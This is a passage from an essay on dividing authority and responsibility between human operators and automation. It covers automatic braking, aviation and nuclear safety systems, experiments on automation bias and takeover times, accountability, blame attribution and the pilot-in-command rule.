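Suppose, using invented figures, that the computer recognises 95 per cent of dangerous situations and correctly detects a driver's failure to brake 98 per cent of the time, and that the driver responds to 70 per cent of warnings. Warnings would then prevent about 65 per cent of the accidents (0.95 × 0.98 × 0.7), and automatic braking would prevent about 93 per cent (0.95 × 0.98).

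In this model, automatic braking always does at least as well as a warning, because the two formulas are the same except that the warning's is multiplied by a factor no greater than one. The model also assumes that the brakes work properly whenever the computer applies them. In practice, the choice between the two depends on what happens when the computer is wrong.

If the traffic is safe and the driver is rightly not braking, the computer intervenes by mistake with probability P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA). This probability is the same whether the computer warns the driver or brakes automatically, but a false warning is annoying and may lead the driver to distrust the system, while needless braking may cause a rear-end collision. The error is less serious when the driver is already braking and the computer fails to detect it. Automatic braking then slows the car a little harder than the driver expected,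 but this should be rare, since a car can easily sense that its brakes are on.

Inagaki and Sheridan do not put costs on these errors. The following calculation is an addition to their model, not part of it. Consider an occasion on which the driver is not braking, and let:

- p be the chance that the traffic is dangerous
- d be the detection rate, P("U"|U)
- f be the false-alarm rate, P("U"|S)
- r be the driver's response rate, P(IA|warning)
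- L be the loss from an accident
- D be the extra cost of a wrong braking over a wrong warning

The factor P("NA"|NA) affects both designs equally and drops out. Automatic braking is the better choice if

p × d × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × f × D.

The left side is the expected loss from accidents that braking would prevent and a warning would not. The right side is the expected extra loss from braking in safe traffic. With p = 0.001, d = 0.95, f = 0.01 and r = 0.7, all again invented, L must be more than about 35 times D. The car would brake wrongly about 35 times for each accident that braking prevented and a warning would not have. If wrong braking did no extra harm except by sometimes causing an equally serious rear-end collision, automatic braking would be worthwhile as long as this happened fewer than about one in 35 times.

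The result depends heavily on how often drivers respond to warnings and how often the sensors raise false alarms. If drivers responded to 95 per cent of warnings, an accident would have to be about 210 times as bad as braking by mistake to justify letting the car take over. If the false-alarm rate were one in a thousand, the figure would fall to about 3.5. A car that checks the road many times a second would need a false-alarm rate per check far below one in a thousand.

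Treating r as fixed probably makes warnings look better than they are. With the values above, the computer would give more than ten false warnings for every true one, and drivers who noticed this would respond to fewer warnings. The formula also gives both designs the same false-alarm rate. But a warning has to leave the driver time to react, so an automatic brake can wait slightly longer and collect more evidence, which should reduce its false alarms.

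Inagaki and Furukawa used a computer simulation to study adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. They compared three designs for a case in which that car brakes harder than the cruise control normally can. The first only alerted the driver, the second braked if the driver didn't respond to the alert, and the third braked and gave the alert at the same time. Inagaki reports significantly more accidents with the first design than with the other two. The simulation assumed that long periods of trouble-free driving make drivers less vigilant, so the result depends on how realistic that assumption is.

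### Preventing a driver from changing lanes

The computer may also detect that a driver is about to do something dangerous, such as moving into the next lane when a faster car is coming up from behind. Inagaki and Sheridan reverse the order of the checks for this case. The computer first infers that the driver intends to change lanes, perhaps from more frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checks whether the lane is clear.

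If it isn't, the computer can give a warning or resist the manoeuvre. Under soft protection, the steering wheel becomes slightly stiffer, but the driver can still turn it by using more force. Under hard protection, the car ignores the driver's steering for a while and the driver cannot override it. If BO means that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre, a warning prevents the accident with probability

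P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|warning).

For soft protection, the last factor becomes P(BO|soft protection). Hard protection does not depend on that factor, so it prevents at least as many accidents as the other two.

When the lane is clear but the computer classifies it as unsafe, a warning annoys the driver, soft protection requires an extra push, and hard protection makes the driver miss the chance to change lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan treat this as an inconvenience, but it could cause a crash. Their computer checks only whether the next lane is clear, so it could block the steering when the driver is swerving to avoid a stopped lorry.

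Intentions are also harder to detect than a foot on the brake, so the computer will sometimes infer a lane change the driver never meant to make. Partial control bothers the driver less than advice when this happens, because a warning would be a nuisance, while silent steering protection would probably go unnoticed by a driver who isn't turning the wheel. Errors about the traffic are hard to eliminate as well, since engineers tend to accept false alarms to miss fewer dangers, and no single threshold suits drivers with different skills and attitudes to risk.

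Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested both cases in a driving simulator, using a computer that never made a mistake. Warnings prevented fewer accidents than automatic action because some drivers disregarded them. The drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against lane changes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine doing what they failed to do, but dislike a machine stopping them from doing what they want. Computer errors can't explain the drivers' reluctance in the simulator, but in real traffic the computer would make some, which would give drivers a better reason to object.

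Soft protection is a compromise. Inagaki (2011) notes in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* that drivers sometimes prefer it even though it may not always stop a dangerous action. He thinks it gives them "a slight chance" to remain the final authority. Whether they can use that chance depends on how the machine responds when they resist it.

Before an Airbus A300 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994, the pilot had unintentionally ordered the computer to abandon the landing and start climbing. He wanted to land, so he pushed the controls to descend, but he did not follow the right procedure for cancelling the climb. According to Inagaki, the computer treated his force on the controls as a disturbance and countered it with a stronger climb command, and the pilot then pushed harder. The computer had not taken over by itself, but the accident shows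 that a pilot's ability to push against automation is useless if pushing does not override it.

Another option is for the human and the machine to steer together all the time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) is a debate about whether this is better than the usual arrangement, in which they take turns. In the paper's version of shared control, the driver continuously feels guiding forces through the steering wheel. De Winter had argued earlier that this improves performance only slightly over manual driving. Abbink replied that it is meant to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's errors. They eventually agreed that sharing works better in moderately complex surroundings and taking turns works better in simple ones. This suggests that full takeovers should be limited to situations a computer can classify easily,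 such as a car braking sharply ahead.

### How existing systems divide the authority

Designers of real systems have settled on very different arrangements, and the amount of time available explains only some of the differences.

| System | Time available | What the automation does | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance in combat aircraft | Very little | Warns, then pulls up if the pilot does not | Pull up first |
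| Ground-proximity warning in airliners | 20 to 30 seconds after the urgent warning | Warns | Act or ignore it |
| TCAS | 15 to 35 seconds to closest approach | Selects a climb or descent | Fly it or ignore it |
| Airbus A320 flight limits | No fixed period | Blocks commands beyond the limits | Turn off certain flight computers |
| Boeing 777 flight limits | No fixed period | Makes the controls heavier near the limits | Push harder |
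| Nuclear plant safety systems | First 30 minutes of a foreseen emergency | Handle the emergency without help | Mostly watch |

The system for combat aircraft is probably the strongest case for letting the machine take over. A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a hard turn and be unable to respond to a warning. The pilot's intent is also rarely in doubt, because pilots almost never mean to fly into the ground. According to Inagaki, the system doesn't interfere if the pilot responds to the warning with an aggressive pull-up, so it takes control only when the pilot hasn't responded and the plane would otherwise crash.

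Airliner crews usually have more time to react than drivers do. The enhanced ground-proximity system gives a first caution 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision and a more urgent warning later, so two trained pilots have a reasonable chance to respond. In a car, a warning may come only a few seconds before impact. Lack of time is therefore a weaker reason to let the machine take over in an airliner than in a car.

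People can still fail to use the time well. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, began to climb as soon as they heard the ground-proximity warning, but they forgot to retract the speed brakes they had extended for the descent. Inagaki believes they could have avoided the mountain if the brakes had retracted automatically when the pilot applied full thrust. This would have been a very limited takeover, since the pilot would have kept command of the climb while the machine retracted the brakes that were hindering it.

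TCAS leaves the whole manoeuvre to the pilots, and the collision near Überlingen in southern Germany shows the risk. On 1 July 2002, an airliner and a cargo aircraft, both fitted with TCAS, were on course to collide. The systems issued coordinated advice for the airliner to climb and the cargo aircraft to descend. The cargo crew followed this advice, but an air traffic controller had just told the airliner's crew to descend, and they did. The aircraft collided, and all 71 people on board died.

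Billings's principle mostly concerns one crew and one machine. At Überlingen, one crew's freedom to reject its TCAS advice made it dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs. Coordinated advice is safe only if both aircraft act on it, which is an argument for automatic manoeuvres that the single-aircraft cases do not provide. But Überlingen is weak evidence that the pilots were too slow, because the crew that rejected the advice responded promptly to the wrong instruction. A firm rule that crews must follow TCAS over a controller would have resolved this conflict while leaving pilots in control, though it would also make crews follow the unnecessary advice that TCAS occasionally gives.

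Airbus's limits are hard, while Boeing's are soft, meaning that the pilot can exceed them by pushing harder. Both leave the pilot to decide where the aircraft goes, as in the Hudson ditching, so they are easier to reconcile with human command than an automatic manoeuvre would be. Hard limits suit cases where exceeding them almost never helps, and soft limits suit cases where it might help and the pilot has time to recognise the exception and override the limit.

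Some warships let the machine take over much more. The US Navy's Aegis combat system has a manual mode, a mode that automates the weapons process but requires an operator to press the fire button, and a fully automatic mode for attacks that leave people too little time to complete the required actions. False alarms are most serious here because a wrong takeover could kill people who were no threat. The commander can choose the mode beforehand, so human judgement still affects the result, but it comes before the attack and with less information.

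The 30-minute period in nuclear plants guards against operators acting too hastily rather than too slowly. In 2000, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh applied the idea of changing authority to managing urgent faults in process control. In related work, Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki simulated how a human and a computer might share the emergency procedure for a burst steam-generator tube in a reactor. They compared levels 5, 6 and 7 of Sheridan's scale, at which the computer waits for approval, allows a limited time for a veto, or acts and then reports. The veto arrangement finished the procedure fastest on average, but acting and then reporting put the least mental load on the operator, so even for this one procedure the best level depended on what the designers wanted to improve.

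### Sensor errors, overreliance and lost skill

The most serious objection is that a machine with a faulty sensor can take control from a person who understands the situation correctly, as happened on the 737 MAX. Inagaki accepts that it is unrealistic to assume the computer never fails. He adds that if it might take over wrongly, operators may have to watch it constantly, which gives them another task when they are busiest.

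Automation that makes too many errors can be worse than none. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that this may happen when an aid's reliability falls below about 70 to 75 per cent. That figure comes from research on aids for human decision-makers and can't simply be applied to automatic brakes. In the braking calculation above, fewer than one in ten interventions is correct, yet automatic braking is still the better choice if accidents are harmful enough. For a system that blocks a driver's steering, 75 per cent reliability might be far too low. Designers have to work out the acceptable error rate for each function, and they should compare independent sensors before giving a computer authority that the operator can't quickly take back.

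Regulators in Japan worried mainly about overreliance. They feared that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could always save them. The country's government, industry and universities had run a joint project on safer cars since 1991, on the assumption that the driver must always be in charge. The cars could already warn drivers and brake automatically in an emergency, but as of 2011, according to Inagaki, manufacturers designed the braking to reduce the damage from a collision, not to avoid it.

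Inagaki separates two mistakes that this worry combines. Overtrust is wrongly judging that a system is trustworthy, and overreliance is acting on that judgement. A driver who uses cruise control every day has many chances to watch it work and may come to trust it too much. Relying on it also lets the driver relax or think about the route. Most drivers rarely or never see emergency braking operate, and when it does, it acts for only a few seconds, which is too short for the driver to do anything useful with the time. Inagaki therefore doubts that people would risk their lives by relying on the system.

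This reply is only partly convincing. The driver may gain little from the few seconds in which the brakes are working, but could spend several minutes looking at a phone on the assumption that they will work if needed. Someone who has heard about the system from a car dealer might assume this without ever having seen it operate. We would need evidence from ordinary driving to know how many people do. De Winter and colleagues describe current emergency braking as able to bring a car to a complete stop, so the technology has moved well beyond the limit the Japanese authorities preferred.

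Warnings can cause overreliance too. In an experiment described by Inagaki, 20 students drove with cruise control that could slow the car only gently. For seven trials in a row, they got an alert when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to handle. On the next trial, the car ahead braked hard but no alert came, and the students were significantly slower to respond. This weakens the argument that warnings are preferable because they keep drivers attentive. People who expect an alert can stop checking the road, and if the alert does not come, the system will not brake for them either.

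The argument from lost skill is weaker for emergency systems than for everyday automation. A driver whose car brakes automatically once in ten years still gets plenty of practice at braking. De Winter and colleagues found that experimental evidence of skill loss from automation is scarce, partly because a good study would have to keep some people from practising for a long time. In an older study, Ammons and colleagues trained people to keep a model aircraft level and on target. After a break of one to two years, the trainees did worse at first than they had at the end of their training. Other studies found that people generally remember such continuous tasks well but forget the steps of procedures more easily.

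Operators who must take over when an emergency system fails are likely to need a rarely used procedure. If designers let the machine handle all the common emergencies, operators will face only the unusual ones and will have less experience of emergencies in general. Regular simulator practice can replace some of that experience for pilots and plant operators, but car drivers seldom get such practice.

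After a takeover, the machine also has to return control to the driver. Inagaki describes a lane-keeping system that has been steering while the driver does little, and then returns the task to make the driver pay attention. It might ask whether the driver wants to steer, announce that it will hand over in a few seconds, or hand over and report it afterwards. If it hands over silently, the driver may let the car drift towards the edge of the lane, expecting a correction that never comes. A brake that takes over for two seconds raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because the driver may not yet understand the situation when control returns.

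### Who answers for a wrong takeover?

Suppose a car brakes hard because its computer mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, and the car behind crashes into it. The driver did not decide to brake and had no time to release the brakes. A competent driver could not have done anything different, so the driver is not to blame unless they ignored a known fault or tampered with the sensors.

The people who designed the system had much more control over the outcome. Months or years earlier, with data and time to think, they set the threshold at which the car would brake, and so decided roughly how many wrong brakings to accept for each accident prevented. They should have to explain that decision, but they are not automatically at fault for the crash, because even the best available threshold will sometimes cause a wrong braking. They would be at fault if, for example, they had ignored test results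 or relied on a single sensor when they could reasonably have compared two.

Adding an override does not necessarily return responsibility to the driver. Inagaki thinks it unrealistic to expect anyone to judge an emergency brake's performance and correct it within a few seconds. An override on such a system gives the driver only nominal authority and can make the driver a moral crumple zone, because the manufacturer can say afterwards that the driver could have intervened. With soft protection that lasts longer, the driver may share the blame, but only if there was time to notice the error and an ordinary driver would think to use the extra force needed to override the system.

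The case is different when a distracted driver doesn't brake and the automatic system fails to take over. The driver has still neglected a duty that the system was meant to back up, and is not excused merely because a better computer would have prevented the crash. The manufacturer may also be at fault, especially if it encouraged drivers to believe that the car would always stop.

If manufacturers must answer for every wrong braking, while drivers answer for every crash that a warning failed to prevent, a manufacturer may choose warnings even when automatic braking would save more lives. But making drivers answer for whatever their cars do gives manufacturers less reason to reduce wrong brakings.

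The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to have the vehicle under control "in all circumstances". Inagaki and Sheridan point out that if this meant the human must always be in control, automatic braking would not be permissible. A less strict reading would allow automatic braking but would not settle who is responsible for it. In December 2009, the Japanese project set up a task force on both authority and responsibility, which covered legal questions among other subjects.

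Whoever has to answer for a wrong takeover will need evidence that the driver cannot supply. A driver who brakes before an ordinary crash can explain why, but when the car takes over, the driver may know only that it suddenly slowed down. The explanation depends on what the sensors recorded and how the manufacturer's software classified it. A manufacturer that lets its cars brake on their own should therefore make them keep that record and let investigators see it.

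## What experiments show about supervision, accountability and blame

Defenders of permanent human responsibility expect supervisors to notice when a machine goes wrong, and to be more careful because they will have to answer for the result. Critics expect supervisors to fail often and the public to blame them anyway. Researchers have tested each of these predictions, though mostly on students, in simulators or with written stories.

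### Can supervisors use the authority they have?

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument that people often cannot supervise automation effectively. By an irony she meant a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks they could not think how to automate. This arbitrary collection of tasks usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. The irony is that a more advanced system may depend more on the operators its designers wanted to remove.

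Taking over manual control requires skill. An experienced process operator can move a plant's output to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. An expert whose skills have faded after years of monitoring may perform like a beginner again, just when something is wrong with the plant and the task is harder than usual. They also can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

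Operators also need a mental picture of what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form one, and Billings later stressed the same need.

Citing experiments from around 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Even an attentive operator may face what Bainbridge called "an impossible task" when checking a computer that engineers installed because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can.

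She wanted to keep operators, and suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if hand control seemed a ridiculous idea. She also wanted automation to fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. For failures that develop within seconds and without warning, she insisted on a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Inagaki's models leave out this last option because they compare human and machine responses in a system that already exists.

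Bainbridge's paper is an argument and reports no experiments. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed case studies from three fields and concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. But case studies can't show how often supervisors fail or under what conditions.

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided some of the first experimental evidence. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After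 about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at catching what it missed than those whose routine varied.

When monitoring was their only task, though, participants detected failures very efficiently, no matter how reliable the routine was. Bainbridge's claim that the task is humanly impossible is therefore too strong, at least for sessions of this length. Participants could watch a machine, but they neglected it when they had other work and its behaviour had become regular. This is not very reassuring for aviation, where pilots nearly always have other work.

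Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, measured the size of the problem in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report for NASA. She had 80 students steer a simulated aircraft while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. She told the students with the aid that it was imperfect but the gauges and map were always right.

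Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, and students without it missed 0.18. These are errors of omission, in which people fail to notice a problem because the automation did not report it. Errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence, were more common. The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

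Yet students with the aid did better overall, giving 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 without it. The table splits their score according to what the aid did. The column for an aid acting alone is an addition to Skitka's results and assumes the aid was connected directly to the response buttons.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct if the aid had acted alone | Average correct with a student supervising |
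|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 88 | 83.03 |
| Said nothing | 6 | 0 | 3.56 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 0 | 2.08 |
| Total | 100 | 88 | 88.67 |

The supervisors caught between five and six of the aid's twelve mistakes and failed to carry out about five of its correct instructions. The number caught may be slightly overstated, because Skitka counted any reaction to an unannounced event as noticing it. Supervision therefore made almost no difference to the total number of errors. Such a supervisor would still be well worth having if the machine's mistakes could kill someone and a missed instruction did little harm, but would be a liability if the harms were reversed.

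The students underestimated the aid's accuracy. They put it at about 82 per cent, but the aid was right about 94 per cent of the time, both in announcing events and in giving instructions. In Inagaki's terms, they over-relied on the aid without overtrusting it. This suggests that telling operators a system is fallible won't be enough to make them check it.

A second person doesn't necessarily help either. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone, and found both equally likely to miss events the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training that focused on these errors made people less likely to follow wrong instructions, but not less likely to miss events. This makes sense, because a wrong instruction gives people something to check.

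Leaving the last step to a person may keep them more alert. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, Hancock (2013) tested this with twelve pilots in a simulator. The pilots steered the aircraft and watched a set of lights and gauges throughout. A third task was to find a target on the ground, identify it and fire the right weapon. The pilots did this third task by hand, the computer did all of it, or the computer did everything except fire.

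Pilots steered least accurately when they handled the targets by hand. Hancock expected full automation to help most with the remaining tasks, but pilots reacted to the lights and gauges faster when they kept control of the firing. This fits his earlier suggestion that people come under strain when they are responsible for an action they can't control. A simpler possible explanation is that counting targets slowed pilots down under full automation. Hancock had told them he would ask how many targets the system had destroyed correctly, to make sure they kept an eye on it. The experiment is also small, with six minutes in each automated condition. It gives modest support to Billings's preference for automation that asks for consent.

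In *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies of how long drivers take to start braking or steering after an automated car needs them to. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the car alerted them with a sound or vibration. They were slower when holding a device or looking away from the road.

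At motorway speed, a car travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. Because this time is an average, designers who allow only 2.7 seconds will give many drivers too little time to respond. Zhang and colleagues found that experiments with slower averages also had wider variation. Drivers may start steering before they are in control. In *Transition to Manual*, a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

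Some drivers do not respond at all, even when they are looking straight at the danger. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. The car in front then moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. The researchers explained the system's limits and the driver's duty to supervise, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Still, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

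These drivers had working controls, could see the hazard and had received instructions. They nominally had everything needed for effective authority except an accurate expectation of what the car would do. The car had performed well for thirty minutes, which led them to expect the wrong thing. Most of the others avoided the object, so under the substitution test a driver who hit it would not automatically be excused. But a manufacturer that relies on drivers to supervise the car should expect a substantial minority to fail in this way.

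It is less certain whether these results apply to power stations and airliners. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when it failed, especially if it had been choosing actions and not just analysing information. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for this trade-off among licensed operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Their result is a good reason not to predict how trained crews will behave from how students behave in experiments.

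Laboratory tasks can also make supervisors look better than they would be at work. Skitka's aid made twelve mistakes in a little over an hour, while a plant operator may wait years for a serious one. And because these tasks fix the right answer beforehand, they can't measure how operators improvise. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object that their field treats human variability as a liability when few of its solutions would work without it. They cite anaesthetic teams who had to reconfigure a new monitor before every heart operation to get a usable display, and did this so regularly that they called the result the "normal" screen.

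On balance, the evidence favours the critics when a rare failure interrupts someone busy with something else, and favours Inagaki when people have only seconds to respond. It weakens the case for human command much less for slower decisions, which these experiments hardly tested.

### Does accountability make supervisors more careful?

Holding people responsible might make them watch a machine they would otherwise neglect. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this on students in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking at the evidence, and it causes both omission and commission errors. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer of these errors. Making them answer for their tracking or response speed did not have the same effect.

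So accountability worked only when it covered the right thing. If an employer questions operators about delays but never asks how they verified an alarm, the operators may learn to avoid delays and not verify alarms. This complicates the rule that a captain answers for everything, since captains learn what their airline actually asks about.

The effect was weaker in professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Telling some pilots that they would be held accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who said they *felt* accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* covers both students and commercial pilots and describes a similar pattern, though it may include the same flights.

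This result has at least two possible explanations. Airline pilots' permanent duty may already make them feel so responsible that an experimenter can't add much. Or conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. The researchers found the link only by sorting the pilots afterwards, so the result can't show which explanation is right. If the first is right, threatening pilots with further consequences would achieve little.

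The pilots' memories were also unreliable. When a false message reported an engine fire, pilots shut the engine down, and many later remembered signs confirming the fire, though none had appeared. An operator's honest account of an accident may therefore be wrong. This weakens the argument that operators must answer for accidents because only they can explain what they saw, and is a good reason to compare their accounts with recorded data.

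A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them search a scene. The aid was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Only the students who weren't accountable made more errors with the less reliable aid. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021) had 40 participants work with an AI system, more as its partners than as its supervisors, and found that accountability led them to share more resources. That may be useful, but it is little evidence of whether they would have noticed the system making a mistake.

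Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it. People who learn this only after making a decision tend to defend what they did. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how the person reached the decision. It helps if people don't know what the audience wants to hear, since they may otherwise just say it.

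Blame after an accident meets few of these conditions. It comes too late to change the decision, it usually concerns the outcome, and the operator knows what the angry audience wants to hear. It can still influence other operators, who see what happened to a colleague and expect the same treatment. But like the nuclear technicians in the double bind, they may learn to protect themselves instead of the plant.

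The experiments therefore give limited support to the incentive argument for human responsibility. They support telling operators in advance that a competent person will ask how they checked the automation. They don't show that severe penalties work better than a conversation, because no student risked losing a licence or going to prison. They also don't show that the effect lasts, since people who stay careful for an hour when they expect an interview may not stay careful through several hundred quiet night shifts.

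### Does fear of punishment hide mistakes?

Punishment can also discourage operators from reporting mistakes, an effect that laboratory studies of attention don't measure. This matters most for near misses, because operators are often the only people who know about them.

Denmark changed its rules in 2001, after Parliament passed a law on incident reporting in aviation. Air traffic controllers had to report incidents, but the authorities would keep the reports confidential and would not punish people for what they reported. The protection did not cover cases such as sabotage or drug use. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an industry and government group called the Global Aviation Information Network, says that Naviair, the Danish air traffic control service, received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after.

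Almost all of the increase must come from events that Danish controllers would previously have kept to themselves or that the old system did not collect, since they are unlikely to have suddenly become sixty times worse at their job. Because the law changed several things at once, nobody can say how much of the increase was due to the end of punishment and how much to confidentiality, publicity or the duty to report. Many of the additional reports were presumably about minor matters. More reports do not by themselves mean fewer accidents, although an organisation can hardly correct a problem it does not know about.

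Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher, found something similar in hospitals without any change in the law. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said than Done* (1996), she studied drug errors in eight nursing units and expected the better-run ones to have fewer, but they had higher rates of detected errors. The most plausible explanation was that nurses in those units were more willing to discuss mistakes, while nurses who feared their manager's reaction hid them. Eight units is a very small sample, and she observed the units as they were instead of assigning managers to them. Still, her result gives a reason not to treat low error counts as evidence that strict discipline works.

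This evidence comes from real workplaces, so it avoids the usual doubt about whether laboratory results apply outside the laboratory, but it is worse at establishing causes. It supports the view that operators are blamed too easily, but it is not evidence against the limited form of human responsibility. The Danish arrangement even resembles that form, because it increased the controllers' duty to give an account while reducing their punishment.

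The controllers could also choose, at least in practice, whether to speak. When everyone already knows about a crash, punishing the operator can't keep it hidden. It can only make the operator less candid and discourage colleagues from reporting smaller events, when those reports might have prevented the next crash.

### Whom do people blame?

The moral crumple zone is a claim about how people assign blame, so researchers can test part of it by describing accidents to people and asking who was at fault. In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked participants about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

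When only one driver made an error, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was human or machine. In other stories, the primary driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to correct the mistake. When one of these drivers was a human and the other a machine, participants blamed the machine less. The researchers worried that the public would react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that juries would therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers.

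The result is what the idea of a moral crumple zone would predict, but it doesn't show that the participants were unfair, because the human in the stories made a real mistake. Someone who thinks that a machine can malfunction but not be negligent could reasonably blame the human more, because of what blame means. Showing that the blame is unfair would require a case in which the human could not reasonably have done better.

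In *Drivers of Partially Automated Vehicles Are Blamed for Crashes That They Cannot Reasonably Avoid* (2022), Beckers, Siebert and colleagues asked people to judge the driver, the car and its manufacturer after a crash in which the automation failed and the driver had to take over immediately. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed the driver most.

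This is stronger evidence for the critics, because participants noticed the loss of effective authority but did not treat it as much of an excuse. A defender of driver responsibility could reply that the driver chose to use the system and accepted a duty to stay alert. That would justify blaming a driver who had stopped watching the road, but not one who had too little time to react.

Other studies have found the opposite tendency. In *Blaming Automated Vehicles in Difficult Situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado compared mistakes by automated cars with mistakes by human drivers. People assigned less blame for mistakes in difficult situations, but they blamed the automated cars more than the humans even when the situation was harder for a machine. In *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation* (2022), Peng Liu and Yong Du also found that people blamed automation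 more than humans for comparable failures, in vehicles where the two work together.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because the studies compared different things. Franklin and colleagues compared a car driving itself with a person driving, so each story had only one driver to blame. Awad and colleagues put a human and a machine in the same car. People may judge machines harshly in general but still blame the human when one was there and should have intervened. If so, adding a human supervisor to an automated system could reduce the blame on the machine without making the system much safer, which is close to Elish's worry. But this difference can't explain Liu and Du's result, since their cases also involved cooperation. How the stories describe each party's fault, or who the participants are, may matter just as much.

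So neither the operator nor the machine always gets the blame. The evidence helps the critics mainly by showing that people can understand that a driver had little chance of preventing an accident and still blame the driver. It does not support the view that operators *ought* to bear that blame, because a common judgement can be mistaken.

These studies also measure first reactions more than considered verdicts. Participants read a short description in which the researchers had already settled who did what, and they didn't face grieving relatives or hear expert witnesses. Accident investigators spend months on the question and can reach a different view, as the President's Commission did after Three Mile Island. Most of the descriptions are about cars. People might expect more of a licensed reactor operator than of an ordinary driver, or they might more readily believe that a reactor's control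 room had confused someone.

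## How the law divides responsibility between operators, manufacturers and employers

Participants in an experiment can blame the driver, the car and the manufacturer for the same accident, without consequences for any of them. Courts have to decide who goes to prison, who loses a licence and who pays compensation. These can be different parties, because punishment and compensation follow different rules.

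A criminal conviction normally requires that the accused behaved culpably, and in Britain and the United States the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. In a claim for compensation, somebody has to bear a loss that has already happened, and the claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A court can divide the loss between several parties, and the law can put it on somebody who did nothing wrong, such as a careful employer.

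### What the pilot-in-command rule leaves open

Billings took his premise from US regulations, mainly 14 CFR 91.3. Under that rule, given in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, the pilot in command "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may break the general operating rules as far as necessary, but must send the regulator a written report if it asks for one.

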